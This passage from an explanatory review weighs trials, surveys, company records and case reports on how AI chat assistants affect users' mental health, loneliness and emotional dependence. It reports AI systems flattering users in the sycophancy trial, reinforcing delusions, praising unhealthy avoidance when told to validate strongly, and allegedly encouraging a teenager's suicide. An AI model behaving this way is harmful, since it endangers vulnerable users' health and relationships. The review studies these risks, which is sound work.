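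The researchers also trained a smaller language model to screen replies for harm, using examples graded by clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors. In tests, it separated clearly safe from clearly harmful advice with 96% accuracy. During the trial it checked every reply, and GPT-4o wrote a new one whenever the smaller model flagged a problem. After reviewing the flagged replies by hand, the researchers judged that 0.09% of all replies were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants, or about 1%, would have seen at least one of these.

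Both figures could be too low, because the researchers reviewed only the replies that the screen caught. Instructions that stressed safety did not detectably reduce the rate. The trial therefore shows how people fare with GPT-4o and an added filter, not with GPT-4o alone.

If each 20-minute conversation had a 1% chance of including a potentially harmful reply, someone who talked every evening would have about a 25% chance of seeing one within a month. Harmful replies probably cluster in certain conversations, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a single session is a poor guide to the risks of heavy use.

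Kuta and colleagues relied on ChatGPT's own safeguards, and no adverse events were reported. But only 36 people in the ChatGPT group answered the final survey, so by the rule of three, the trial could have missed an event that affects up to 8% of users.

Vowels and colleagues read the transcripts of Amanda's conversations and found three that raised a possible safety concern. Amanda followed up in one of them, discussing ways to cope and suggesting therapy to a woman who cried a lot. It did not follow up when another person said they "feel like just giving up" or when a third described severe anxiety and low self-esteem. Three cases are too few to estimate how often the model misses such signs. But these messages came up even though the researchers had excluded anyone who reported suicidal thoughts, domestic violence or frequent emotional abuse, so they should be more common in ordinary use,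 without such screening.

### How use in the trials differs from ordinary use

The trials gave people a timetable that general assistants lack. Kuta and colleagues asked for three conversations a week, sent two reminder emails a week and had participants confirm each week that they had done what was asked. This schedule had a clear end date and provided some of the accountability that a human guide would. Part of ChatGPT's apparent benefit may come from that routine. But people who have to talk on schedule may have little to discuss that day, while ordinary users turn to an assistant when something is wrong.

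Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in another, and the human was another participant. Among the 944 people, only those who had preferred the AI rated its support as better than a human's.

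A trial that assigns an assistant to everyone could therefore understate how much willing users like it. This matters less for the trial by Kuta and colleagues, because most of its volunteers were enthusiastic about AI or open to it. The similar empathy ratings for Nancy and ChatGPT also suggest that a better-liked conversation does not necessarily reduce symptoms.

None of these trials followed people's symptoms for more than about a month. The best long-term evidence on a generative chatbot comes from a different kind of product, a maternal health chatbot. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a US trial with 400 pregnant women and new parents from racial and ethnic minorities. Half got the chatbot and half got monthly children's books. After 12 months, the groups differed by only 0.2 points on the PHQ-9 (from 1.1 in the chatbot's favour to 0.6 against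 it) and 0.1 on the GAD-7. The chatbot was not designed as therapy and the trial did not select people for distress, so there may have been little room for improvement. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that access to a chatbot will improve mental health over a year.

Evidence is also lacking on people already in therapy. In a registered trial listed by Syfrah (2025), these participants are asked to use a chatbot such as ChatGPT alongside their usual sessions, with depression (PHQ-9) and anxiety (GAD-7) scores measured at four and eight weeks. The results would help show whether an assistant adds anything to therapy and whether a therapist's involvement changes the risks.

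## Trials that measured loneliness and emotional dependence

The trials of ChatGPT and GPT-4o mostly measured symptoms and well-being. But someone can feel less depressed and still see less of their friends, or become upset when the assistant is unavailable. Newer trials have looked for these effects over five days to a month. Most of the average effects were small, and the trials provide little information about heavy use over years.

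### Why older trials recorded so little

Researchers who tested fixed courses had little reason to measure emotional dependence, because a written lesson can't reply to its reader and the usual worry was that people would use the programme too little. Some trials, including the Mexican one, asked about loneliness, but few asked whether a programme had taken the place of friends. One exception is the online positive psychology course, which some users felt dependent on. The good safety record of unguided courses therefore covers worsening symptoms, but not dependence or displaced relationships.

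Newer studies measure these outcomes with questions that do not amount to a diagnosis. Many assess loneliness with a version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which measures how often people have feelings such as "I am no longer close to anyone". To detect whether AI use displaces human contact, researchers ask how many people participants met in person, how long they spent socialising or whom they would go to for advice. To measure dependence, they ask how sad participants feel when a conversation ends and whether they want to discuss problems with the AI between sessions.

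### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and one of three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Shi and colleagues, who describe what appears to be the same trial, report that participants had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. About 43% of conversations in the personal groups involved emotional support, compared with 10% in the open-ended groups.

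Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. The trial could easily have missed a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, since each mode had only about 327 people. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether using it made people more or less lonely.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), which covers the same trial and records from the ChatGPT platform, found that heavy users, such as the top tenth, tended to show signs of emotional dependence and socialise less. This does not show that heavy use caused these problems, because participants chose how much they used ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned only how they used it.

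### Making a model more or less friendly

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how much a language model behaved like a friend. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers as it produces a reply. The researchers found a set of adjustments to these numbers that made the replies warmer when added and more distant when subtracted. They controlled how friendly the model was by changing the size of the adjustments, and participants could not easily override this through conversation.

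They made five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in this way. The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and showed interest in the user. The most relationship-avoiding version was cold and formal. In one trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They discussed either personal and emotional topics or UK politics, and the model either could or could not draw on their earlier chats. In a second trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered a survey a month later.

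Kirk and colleagues asked whether people would keep wanting the conversations even as they enjoyed them less, as can happen with gambling. Participants' liking for the relationship-seeking versions did fade. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated these versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session and 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

Their attachment did not fade in the same way. Participants felt 6 points sadder when conversations with a relationship-seeking version ended. This sadness grew over the month in every group, but mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. The table shows other effects of friendliness and topic.

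| Outcome | Relationship-seeking, compared with relationship-avoiding | Emotional topics, compared with politics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood (0 to 100) | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 to 100) | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information (0 to 100) | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0 to 100) | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Emotional health, in standard deviations | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) | −0.06 (−0.11 to −0.01) |

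The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the model's friendliness did. People who bring their troubles to an assistant could therefore come to rely on it even if the company makes it more formal. The gap in reliance between emotional and political conversations also grew, from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth.

Friendliness did not improve emotional health (depression, anxiety and well-being combined) or social health (loneliness and social contact combined). Participants felt slightly better right after talking to a relationship-seeking version, but this benefit shrank over the month.

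Participants who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The emotional conversations may not have harmed them, because their emotional health was about the same as that of people in the second trial, who had talked to the AI only once (a difference of 0.01, −0.04 to 0.07). The politics group did better than people who had talked about politics once. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may take time that people could have spent on something more useful. But they did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so comparisons between them are weaker evidence than the others.

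Over the month, 23% of participants became sadder about parting from the AI while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of developing dependency. Relationship-seeking versions produced one more such case for every 23 people than relationship-avoiding versions did. Among people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking version, there was one more case for every 11 people than among those who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding version, which would be a rise from about 18% to 27%.

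The researchers put every participant into one of four patterns, so a slight rise in sadness and a slight fall in liking could be enough to include someone in these figures. That person could still sleep, work and see friends as before, so the figures are not rates of harm.

In a final test, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Those who said goodbye reported more sadness at parting, but some may have done it only to be polite. Participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking versions than to relationship-avoiding ones.

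The results are relevant to general assistants because many of them are already moderately friendly. On the researchers' friendliness scale, which runs from −1 to +1, the median model released in 2025 scored 0.28. Appeal and attachment were highest at 0.5, and the friendliest version, at 1, put people off. A company that adjusted its assistant to please users in short tests could therefore end up near the setting that produces the most attachment.

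### Replika compared with word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion, or playing word games such as Wordle. The 155 people who finished took part on 6.6 days a week on average.

Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. With fewer than 80 people in each group at the end, the trial could have missed an effect of up to about 0.3 standard deviations. After one and two weeks, Replika users expressed a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to (1.9 compared with 1.5 on a five-point scale), but by day 21 the difference had disappeared. The chatbot may have briefly made people more aware of wanting company, or the difference may be due to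 chance.

Participants who began with a stronger wish for connection tended to see Replika as more humanlike. Those who saw it that way also reported larger, mostly positive effects on their relationships, but they did not score differently on the social health questionnaire. These are correlations, and people who enjoy a chatbot may both see it as humanlike and credit it when things go well with their family.

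This result is mildly reassuring for general assistants, because Replika is designed to encourage a bond. But the researchers paid participants to use it for a set time each day and asked them not to disclose sensitive information. A lonely person who talks to an assistant for two hours every night may fare differently.

### Agreement over three weeks

An assistant that usually takes the user's side could make friends seem less understanding by comparison. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested this by randomly assigning 1,364 US adults to one of three versions of GPT-4o or to no AI. The sycophantic version actively affirmed the user's views and reasoning, and the other two were neutral and challenging. The AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship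 or neglecting sleep.

People who used the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, an effect size of 0.20), but they spent about as much time with other people (−0.03). Most participants still preferred asking close friends and family for advice over asking the AI, though this preference was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group, also on a seven-point scale.

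Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the lower satisfaction to a change in what people compare their friends with. Participants felt more understood by other people than by the AI, but by only 0.13 points with the sycophantic version, compared with 0.56 with the neutral one. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the researchers randomly assigned the version, not the feeling of being understood. In a separate study of 1,099 people, they tested whether the AI turned people against those they were in conflict with. One sycophantic conversation did not increase blame or make people less willing to consider the other person's view, though many such conversations about the same person could still do so.

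The effect may differ in size for ordinary assistants. The researchers chose topics on which agreement could do harm, and they removed affirming language from the neutral version's replies in a second step. A standard assistant probably falls between the two versions. These comparisons also measure the effect of agreement, not of using an assistant instead of none.

Giving users a choice of style may not solve the problem. In another of the team's studies, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to choose it because they felt understood and found it easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

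### Memory and personal information

Users could feel closer to an assistant that remembers personal details about them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested this with 992 people who discussed relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model had summaries of their earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third group's model had no personal information.

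Closeness to the AI rose by about 0.15 points per session in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. Repeated sessions seem to matter more for closeness than the model's memory does. Five days is a short time to build up useful memories, but Kirk and colleagues also found that a month of memory had no effect on emotional or social health.

The number of personal details in people's messages to the AI grew faster in the group whose model remembered earlier conversations, but participants in this group did not rate their conversations as more revealing. People may therefore share more with an assistant that has a memory without noticing that they are doing so.

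Akbulut and colleagues also report that people became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, except in the one group of three whose model had a questionnaire profile. This finding is less certain than the results on closeness. The main figures compare comfort with humans and comfort with chatbots after the study, so they do not measure whether comfort with humans fell. The study also had no group without AI to show whether the answers would have changed anyway.

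### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests displacement more directly by taking AI away from regular users. The researchers recruited 625 US adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They paid one group to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other for one day. A browser extension blocked the main services, and the researchers checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

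Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. This group also saw more people in person (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more supported (0.10). Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

The participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they could not ask ChatGPT. People who can put every question to an assistant may therefore lose many small exchanges like these, even if they don't treat the assistant as a friend.

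The effect was larger among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but it did not depend on how much time they spent with AI each day. Long-term users may have got out of the habit of asking other people. They may also differ from newer users in other ways, since account age was not randomly assigned.

The trial has several weaknesses. Participants knew what they had given up, and some may have expected to feel more sociable. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus, compared with less than $6 for the one-day group, and 86% of the two-week group finished the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The researchers adjusted for this uneven dropout and got similar results. At the later follow-up, the two-week group reported using AI less than the one-day group, but the ChatGPT records that people shared showed no significant difference. If participants misjudged their AI use, they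 may also have misjudged their loneliness.

Giving up AI for two weeks had no significant effect on participants' emotional state or general well-being. If many regular users were emotionally dependent on it, stopping should have upset them. But only people willing to stop for $40 a week could join, which probably kept out those who would have missed it most.

### Whether a month can stand for years

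None of these trials tested people for longer than a month, and their results give conflicting hints about what happens later. Kirk and colleagues found that the appeal of a friendly model faded, which might lead people to gradually stop using it. But sadness at parting rose by 1.9 points a week on a 100-point scale. At that rate it would cover the whole scale in about a year, so the increase must level off, but that could happen after five weeks or after thirty.

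The longest follow-up comes from an observational study of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to fictional characters and other personas. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so at follow-up. Those most involved with chatbots at follow-up spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

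The pattern fits the displacement that Zhao and colleagues found, but the associations are weak. Each standard deviation of chatbot use was associated with an estimated change in well-being of only −0.02 standard deviations by way of in-person contact. The second survey also measured chatbot use and in-person contact at the same time, so it can't show which changed first. Someone who moved to a new city, for example, might have lost touch with friends before turning to chatbots. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* covers another observational study, by Folk and Dunn, who urged caution because their analyses were exploratory.

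A month-long trial can show how quickly people grow close to an assistant and whether moderate use causes serious harm to many users. It is too short to show what happens to a teenager who asks an assistant about every argument for five years, a period in which friendships form or fail to form. The effect was larger among long-term ChatGPT users, so short trials with new users may understate how much assistants displace human relationships.

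### How much weight small effects deserve

The small average effects are partly reassuring. Randomised differences in loneliness and social satisfaction were about 0.2 standard deviations or less, and no trial found that a month of AI conversations seriously damaged the average person's emotional health. If moderate use often caused severe dependence within weeks, trials of one or two thousand people should have found larger effects. The advice trial by Luettgau and colleagues also found no lasting change in well-being.

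As with symptom scores, a small average increase in loneliness could hide a minority who become much lonelier. Even a small shift that affected everyone equally would matter across a large population. Suppose 10% of people are above a threshold for severe loneliness and scores follow a bell curve. If an assistant made everyone 0.10 standard deviations lonelier, the share above the threshold would rise to about 12%, or roughly 19 more people in every thousand.

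Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the effects of agreement were concentrated in people with weaker social ties, which counts against the idea that only isolated users are at risk. But trials of ordinary adults include few of the heaviest users. In the main trial by Kirk and colleagues, 4% of participants, about 80 people, already used AI every day for companionship or emotional support. They were spread over five versions of the model, which is far too few to show how such users respond. The conversations in that trial also totaled less than an hour a week.

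The evidence better supports a reassuring forecast for someone who talks to an assistant for a few minutes a day over a month. The size of the risk to someone who relies on it for hours a day over years is unknown, and the small average effect in short trials does not justify assuming it is zero. Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by counting how many people in each group became lonelier by more than measurement error, as the iCBT trials did for depression.

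## Surveys, usage records and case reports

The trials of loneliness and dependence lasted a month at most and included few heavy users. Surveys, company records and case reports cover ordinary use, including by people whom trials leave out. But the people in these sources chose whether and how much to use an assistant, so it is hard to separate the assistant's effects from the troubles that led them to it.

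### What repeat users report

*Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 270 adults in 29 countries who had used ChatGPT for emotional support more than once or twice. The researchers found them in April 2024 by screening 4,387 people on Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. About 38% lived in South Africa, and 27% reported a diagnosed mental health disorder. Only 6% sought this support almost every day or more often, while 36% did so less than once a month.

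Among respondents, 37% rated ChatGPT "very helpful", 36% "helpful" and 26% "a little helpful", and only one person chose "not helpful at all". People said they felt calmer, less judged and able to talk without burdening anyone. One woman turned to ChatGPT after a break-up because she felt guilty about how much she had already said to her friends. Others found the replies cold or too general, and one man complained that ChatGPT "only told me to visit a doctor". Some felt ashamed of seeking comfort from a program.

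These answers are good evidence of why people come back and what puts them off, but weak evidence of benefit, partly because the researchers excluded anyone who had tried ChatGPT for support only once or twice. Suppose 100 people try it, 50 find it useless and stop, and 49 of the other 50 call it helpful. A survey of repeat users would find 98% satisfaction, although only 49 of the 100 people who tried ChatGPT found it helpful.

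The rating scale also had no option for harm, so someone who felt worse could only choose "not helpful at all". People can be wrong about what helped them, as the group therapy results in the Kai trial suggest.

The complaints may be out of date. The survey took place before GPT-4o was released, at about the time standard GPT-4 was giving Afghan women replies close to a refusal. Newer models discuss personal problems more readily. Luo and colleagues also suggest that some of the coldness came from safeguards that refer people to professional help when they mention subjects such as suicide. Such a referral can be correct but unwelcome, so a company that relied on satisfaction ratings might remove the safeguard.

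### What OpenAI's records count

Company records include people who would never volunteer for a study. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated how many users show signs of serious distress in a given week. According to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so the share with signs of suicidal planning converts to:

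0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the total could be anywhere from 1.2 million to about 3 million.

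OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these estimates a great deal, because the conversations are so rare. Suppose 100 in every 100,000 users express suicidal plans in a week. Software that detects 80 of them and wrongly flags 70 other people would count 150, or 0.15%. It would classify about 99.9% of users correctly, yet nearly half of its flags would be wrong.

The shares also cover only one week. The share for a whole year would be between 0.15%, if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, and 7.8%, if they were different people each week.

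None of these figures measures harm caused by ChatGPT. Someone who describes a suicide plan may have made it before opening the app, and the conversation could make an attempt more likely, make it less likely or have no effect. Many callers to crisis lines also have suicidal thoughts, which isn't evidence that crisis lines cause them. OpenAI could measure an effect by giving a random half of its users a different version of the model and comparing how often each group later showed signs of distress.

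The attachment figure comes closest to measuring a harm, because nobody can become attached to ChatGPT without using it. OpenAI looks for signs that the attachment comes at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. But some of these users may have lost touch with their friends before they started using ChatGPT.

OpenAI does not seem to have updated these shares in 2026. If they had stayed the same, the 1.2 billion weekly users the company reported in September 2026 would include 1.8 million with signs of suicidal planning. But the models and the people who use them have changed since OpenAI published the shares.

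The company's first report on teenagers, from October 2026, instead covers how long they use ChatGPT. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports this figure as an average and adds that fewer than 2% of teenagers used ChatGPT for more than three hours straight. A group with a low average can still include some heavy users. If 1% of teenagers used ChatGPT for three hours every day and the rest averaged 13 minutes, the overall average would still be under 15 minutes.

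### Many kinds of harm, but no rates

Academic research has not established how common these harms are either. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, examined 119 papers and listed 22 types of harm or risk, including false information, emotional dependence and the sudden loss of a chatbot when its maker shuts it down. All 22 come from 32 papers that contain no new data, such as essays and editorials. The researchers conclude that the rates of these harms and their impact on users remain unclear.

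| Subject | Papers | Most common type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in general | 32 | Conceptual papers (32) |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | Tests of replies to invented or standard messages (18) |
| Over-reliance on chatbots for thinking and study | 15 | Correlations (5) |
| Dependence on chatbots | 36 | Correlations at one point in time (19) |
| "AI psychosis" | 7 | Conceptual papers (6) |

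Privacy problems came up in 13 of the 32 conceptual papers, and false information and bias each came up in 12. These counts reflect the writers' concerns and don't measure how often the problems affect users. The review also left out papers about benefits and did not grade the quality of the studies, so the number of problems it lists is not evidence that chatbots do more harm than good.

Estimates of how many users are dependent on chatbots vary widely with how dependence is defined and measured. Diel and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 chatbot users in which 76% had mild to moderate dependence. That is about 500 times the share of ChatGPT users with signs of strong attachment in OpenAI's records. The survey used a questionnaire, while OpenAI counted only signs that appeared in one week's conversations. Many dependence questionnaires adapt questions about smartphones or social media, and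 nobody has checked them against clinical assessments. The true share of users with a serious problem could be far from either estimate.

### Delusions and deaths

The most alarming reports concern people who lost touch with reality during long conversations. ChatGPT users describe such delusions in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* says only that chatbots "may have caused" AI psychosis in a small number of cases.

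Several papers in the review by Diel and colleagues suggest how an assistant could turn a user's suspicion into a firmer belief. A user mentions a suspicion, such as that a neighbour is sending them signals, and the assistant agrees that the pattern is striking. The user takes this as independent confirmation and states the belief more firmly. The assistant, whose replies draw on the earlier messages, then agrees with the stronger version. Long conversations at night could add to the risk by cutting into sleep and time with other people.

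There is little evidence for this account. Of the seven papers on AI psychosis, only one has new data. It tested how models replied to simulated users whose messages became increasingly delusional. The models reinforced the delusions to varying degrees, and more readily when the user only hinted at them. Because the users were simulated, the test can't show whether this reinforcement makes people ill.

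A detailed case report can provide stronger evidence if doctors know what the person was like before the conversations, can read the transcripts, and see the delusions fade when the person stops using the chatbot and return when they resume. Even then, many patients start medication or enter hospital when they stop using the chatbot, which could explain the recovery.

Single cases can also reveal a risk that nobody had thought to measure. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. One participant in the survey by Luo and colleagues also talked to ChatGPT when she felt suicidal, because she did not want to worry people she knew. An assistant may make it easier to keep such thoughts from people who could help. But the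 woman in NPR's story might have hidden them even without ChatGPT, and we cannot tell from her death what effect the conversations had.

Evidence from lawsuits needs similar care. In August 2025, a California family sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam Raine, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. A year later, Diel and colleagues still described the claims in such lawsuits as unadjudicated. A verdict would settle who is legally responsible for one death, but not how often assistants contribute to deaths or help prevent them. Court cases can still be useful to researchers if they make complete conversations public.

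### The missing denominator

To estimate a rate of harm from case reports, researchers need to know how many people used the product and how many of them would have come to harm without it. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. Among 800 million ChatGPT users, that would be 80,000 deaths a year if ChatGPT had no effect, and many of these people would have used it shortly before they died. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the suicide rate by 1%, the number of deaths would change by 800 a year. A few dozen reported cases are compatible with either an increase or a decrease, because reporters hear about only some of the deaths and rarely hear about people whom a conversation helped to stay alive.

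Collections of cases have the same problem. Futurism's *Harm Induction* covers a search by the researchers Frances and Ramos that connected at least 27 chatbots with serious mental health outcomes. The report on the search did not give the number of incidents found. MindDoc is one of the chatbots, although in the trial by Kerber and colleagues its users were less likely than people in usual care to get worse after eight weeks. Being on such a list is therefore weak evidence that a product does more harm than good.

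Psychiatric records could provide part of the denominator for estimating how often delusions are linked to chatbot use. Suppose a hospital searches the records of 10,000 patients and finds 20 whose delusions a clinician linked to a chatbot. That is 0.2% of all patients, but if only 1,000 of them used chatbots, it is 2% of users. If clinicians seldom asked about chatbots, both figures would be too low. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a survey of people seeking psychotherapy at a German university clinic, notes that there are few estimates of chatbot use among patients. Even with good records, researchers would need to compare chatbot users with similar patients who did not use chatbots.

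### Whether distress comes before heavy use

Many studies find that people who depend on chatbots are more depressed, anxious or lonely. Chatbots could be harming them, but distress could also lead people to chatbots, which is known as reverse causation.

The best evidence on this question in the review by Diel and colleagues is a study that surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Those with more anxiety and depression in the first survey tended to be more dependent on chatbots in the second, but early dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. Wanting to escape problems seemed to explain part of the link. In another study, Danish high school students said low mood and loneliness prompted them to talk to a chatbot for support.

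These results favour reverse causation as the main explanation, at least for teenagers. They don't rule out harm to a minority, or effects that come and go between two surveys. The review also cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers in which the link between chatbot use and loneliness ran in both directions.

Reverse causation is a particular problem with psychosis. People early in a first episode often search the web for explanations of what they are experiencing, and many may now ask an assistant instead. Their conversations would then contain delusional ideas even if the assistant did nothing to cause them.

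When the companion chatbot Soulmate shut down, researchers interviewed 58 of its users, who compared the loss to a death. Some tried to recreate their companion with another chatbot. The users' distress cannot have caused the shutdown, so this is fairly direct evidence that losing a chatbot can cause grief. The interviews don't show how many users felt this way, because people who hardly noticed the shutdown had little reason to take part. Grief may also be less common with a general assistant, which people use for many other things.

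### Risks that users do not notice

Surveys miss problems that users cannot see, so researchers also ask experts to judge assistants' replies. The study by Chi and colleagues compares the two most directly, and its lay raters overlooked many endorsements of a poster's views. That result is based on only 30 endorsements, so the share that lay raters notice could be from 42% to 75%. Lay raters were better at spotting comfort, catching 86% of cases.

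Even the trained raters often disagreed about endorsement. Their agreement was 0.40, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.80 for comfort. Endorsement isn't always a mistake, since someone whose manager has treated them unfairly may need to hear that it was unfair. The lay raters also judged replies to other people's posts, not their own. Someone in the middle of a dispute might be even less likely to notice that an assistant has taken their side, but the study did not test this.

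Replies can become warmer and less safe at the same time. For *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents*, Lalwani and Salam (2026) wrote 80 messages with the help of a language model, each asking for support with something unhealthy, such as hiding alcohol from relatives. They sent these to six models under three conditions: no added instruction, an instruction to be supportive, and an instruction to strongly validate the user's feelings. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 2.

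| Average score | No instruction | Supportive | Strongly validating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 1.69 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| Constructive support | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.06 |
| Recognising risk | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.26 |
| Suggesting human or professional help | 1.26 | 1.16 | 0.75 |

The supportive instruction increased empathy with no significant loss of safety. The strongly validating instruction made four of the six models much less safe, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax-M2 stayed about as safe. When a user asked for encouragement to keep avoiding all conversation, several replies praised the avoidance as independence. A person who wanted approval would probably rate such a reply highly.

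The researchers checked a tenth of GPT-4o's scores against their own ratings, not those of clinicians. They also designed every message to invite a bad reply, so the scores can't show how often bad replies occur in ordinary use. News reports sometimes treat results from this kind of test as rates in ordinary use. ABC7 News reports that, by OpenAI's own admission, ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time. The figure seems to come from a test on more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm, which OpenAI chose because they were likely to go wrong. An updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of them.

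Tests like these may also understate some risks, because researchers usually start a new conversation for each message. Diel and colleagues note that replies get worse as a conversation goes on, and real users often have long histories with an assistant.

OpenAI also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare more than 1,800 replies to difficult messages. The clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the subject. However, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Most trials of general assistants used GPT-4o, so their results may overstate the harm from newer models. That assumes better ratings lead to better outcomes for users, which nobody has shown.

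Outside testers can find failures that families would not notice, such as a missing alert to parents. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), testers wrote openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to parents' accounts. ChatGPT sent no alerts to the parents' accounts.

OpenAI disputes the test. The company said that alerts can take hours to start working and that most of the tests had probably ended by then, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. The testers replied that some accounts had been linked long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

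### How these harms compare with those in trials

| Harm | Randomised trials | Surveys, records and case reports |
|---|---|---|
| Worse depression or anxiety | Usually less common with self-help programmes than without them | Seldom measured over time |
| Suicidal behaviour | Too rare for most trials; more self-harm among patients offered one online skills course | Signs of planning in 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users; lawsuits that allege encouragement |
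| Delusions or mania | Little data, because researchers often exclude people at risk; more symptoms of mania with one insomnia course | Possible signs in 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users; individual accounts of delusions |
| Emotional dependence | Small average effects within a month | Estimates from 0.15% to 76%, depending on the definition |
| Feeling dismissed | 22.6% of users of one online course | A complaint of some ChatGPT users |

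Trial results differ from news reports and lawsuits mainly because trials measure common changes across all participants, while the reports and lawsuits arise from rare and severe events. Both could be accurate, because an assistant could slightly reduce depression in most users and still trigger psychosis in too few for a trial to detect.

For common outcomes such as depression scores, the trials deserve more weight, and nothing in the surveys or records justifies changing the forecast that 5% to 11% of users will deteriorate. For delusions and suicide, the case reports show what researchers should look for. In future trials, researchers could ask every participant a few extra questions about new suspicious or grandiose beliefs and about thoughts they had told only the assistant, then compare the answers with those of a control group.

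## Estimating benefits and harms for a thousand users

Suppose 1,000 adults with mild to moderate symptoms of depression talk to a general assistant about their problems for a month instead of getting no help. On the available evidence, about 84 more of them would see their depression score halve, and about 18 fewer would get clearly worse. But the benefit could plausibly be anything from zero to about 144 people, and the assistant could increase the number who get worse. Rare, severe harms need to be considered separately, because the trials can only set a loose upper limit on how often they occur.

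### What would happen without an assistant

Trials of unguided iCBT supply most of the starting figures because they are much larger than the ChatGPT trials. The estimate makes four assumptions about the same 1,000 people if they got no help:

- Their PHQ-9 scores would have a standard deviation of 5.4 points, as in the iCBT trials.
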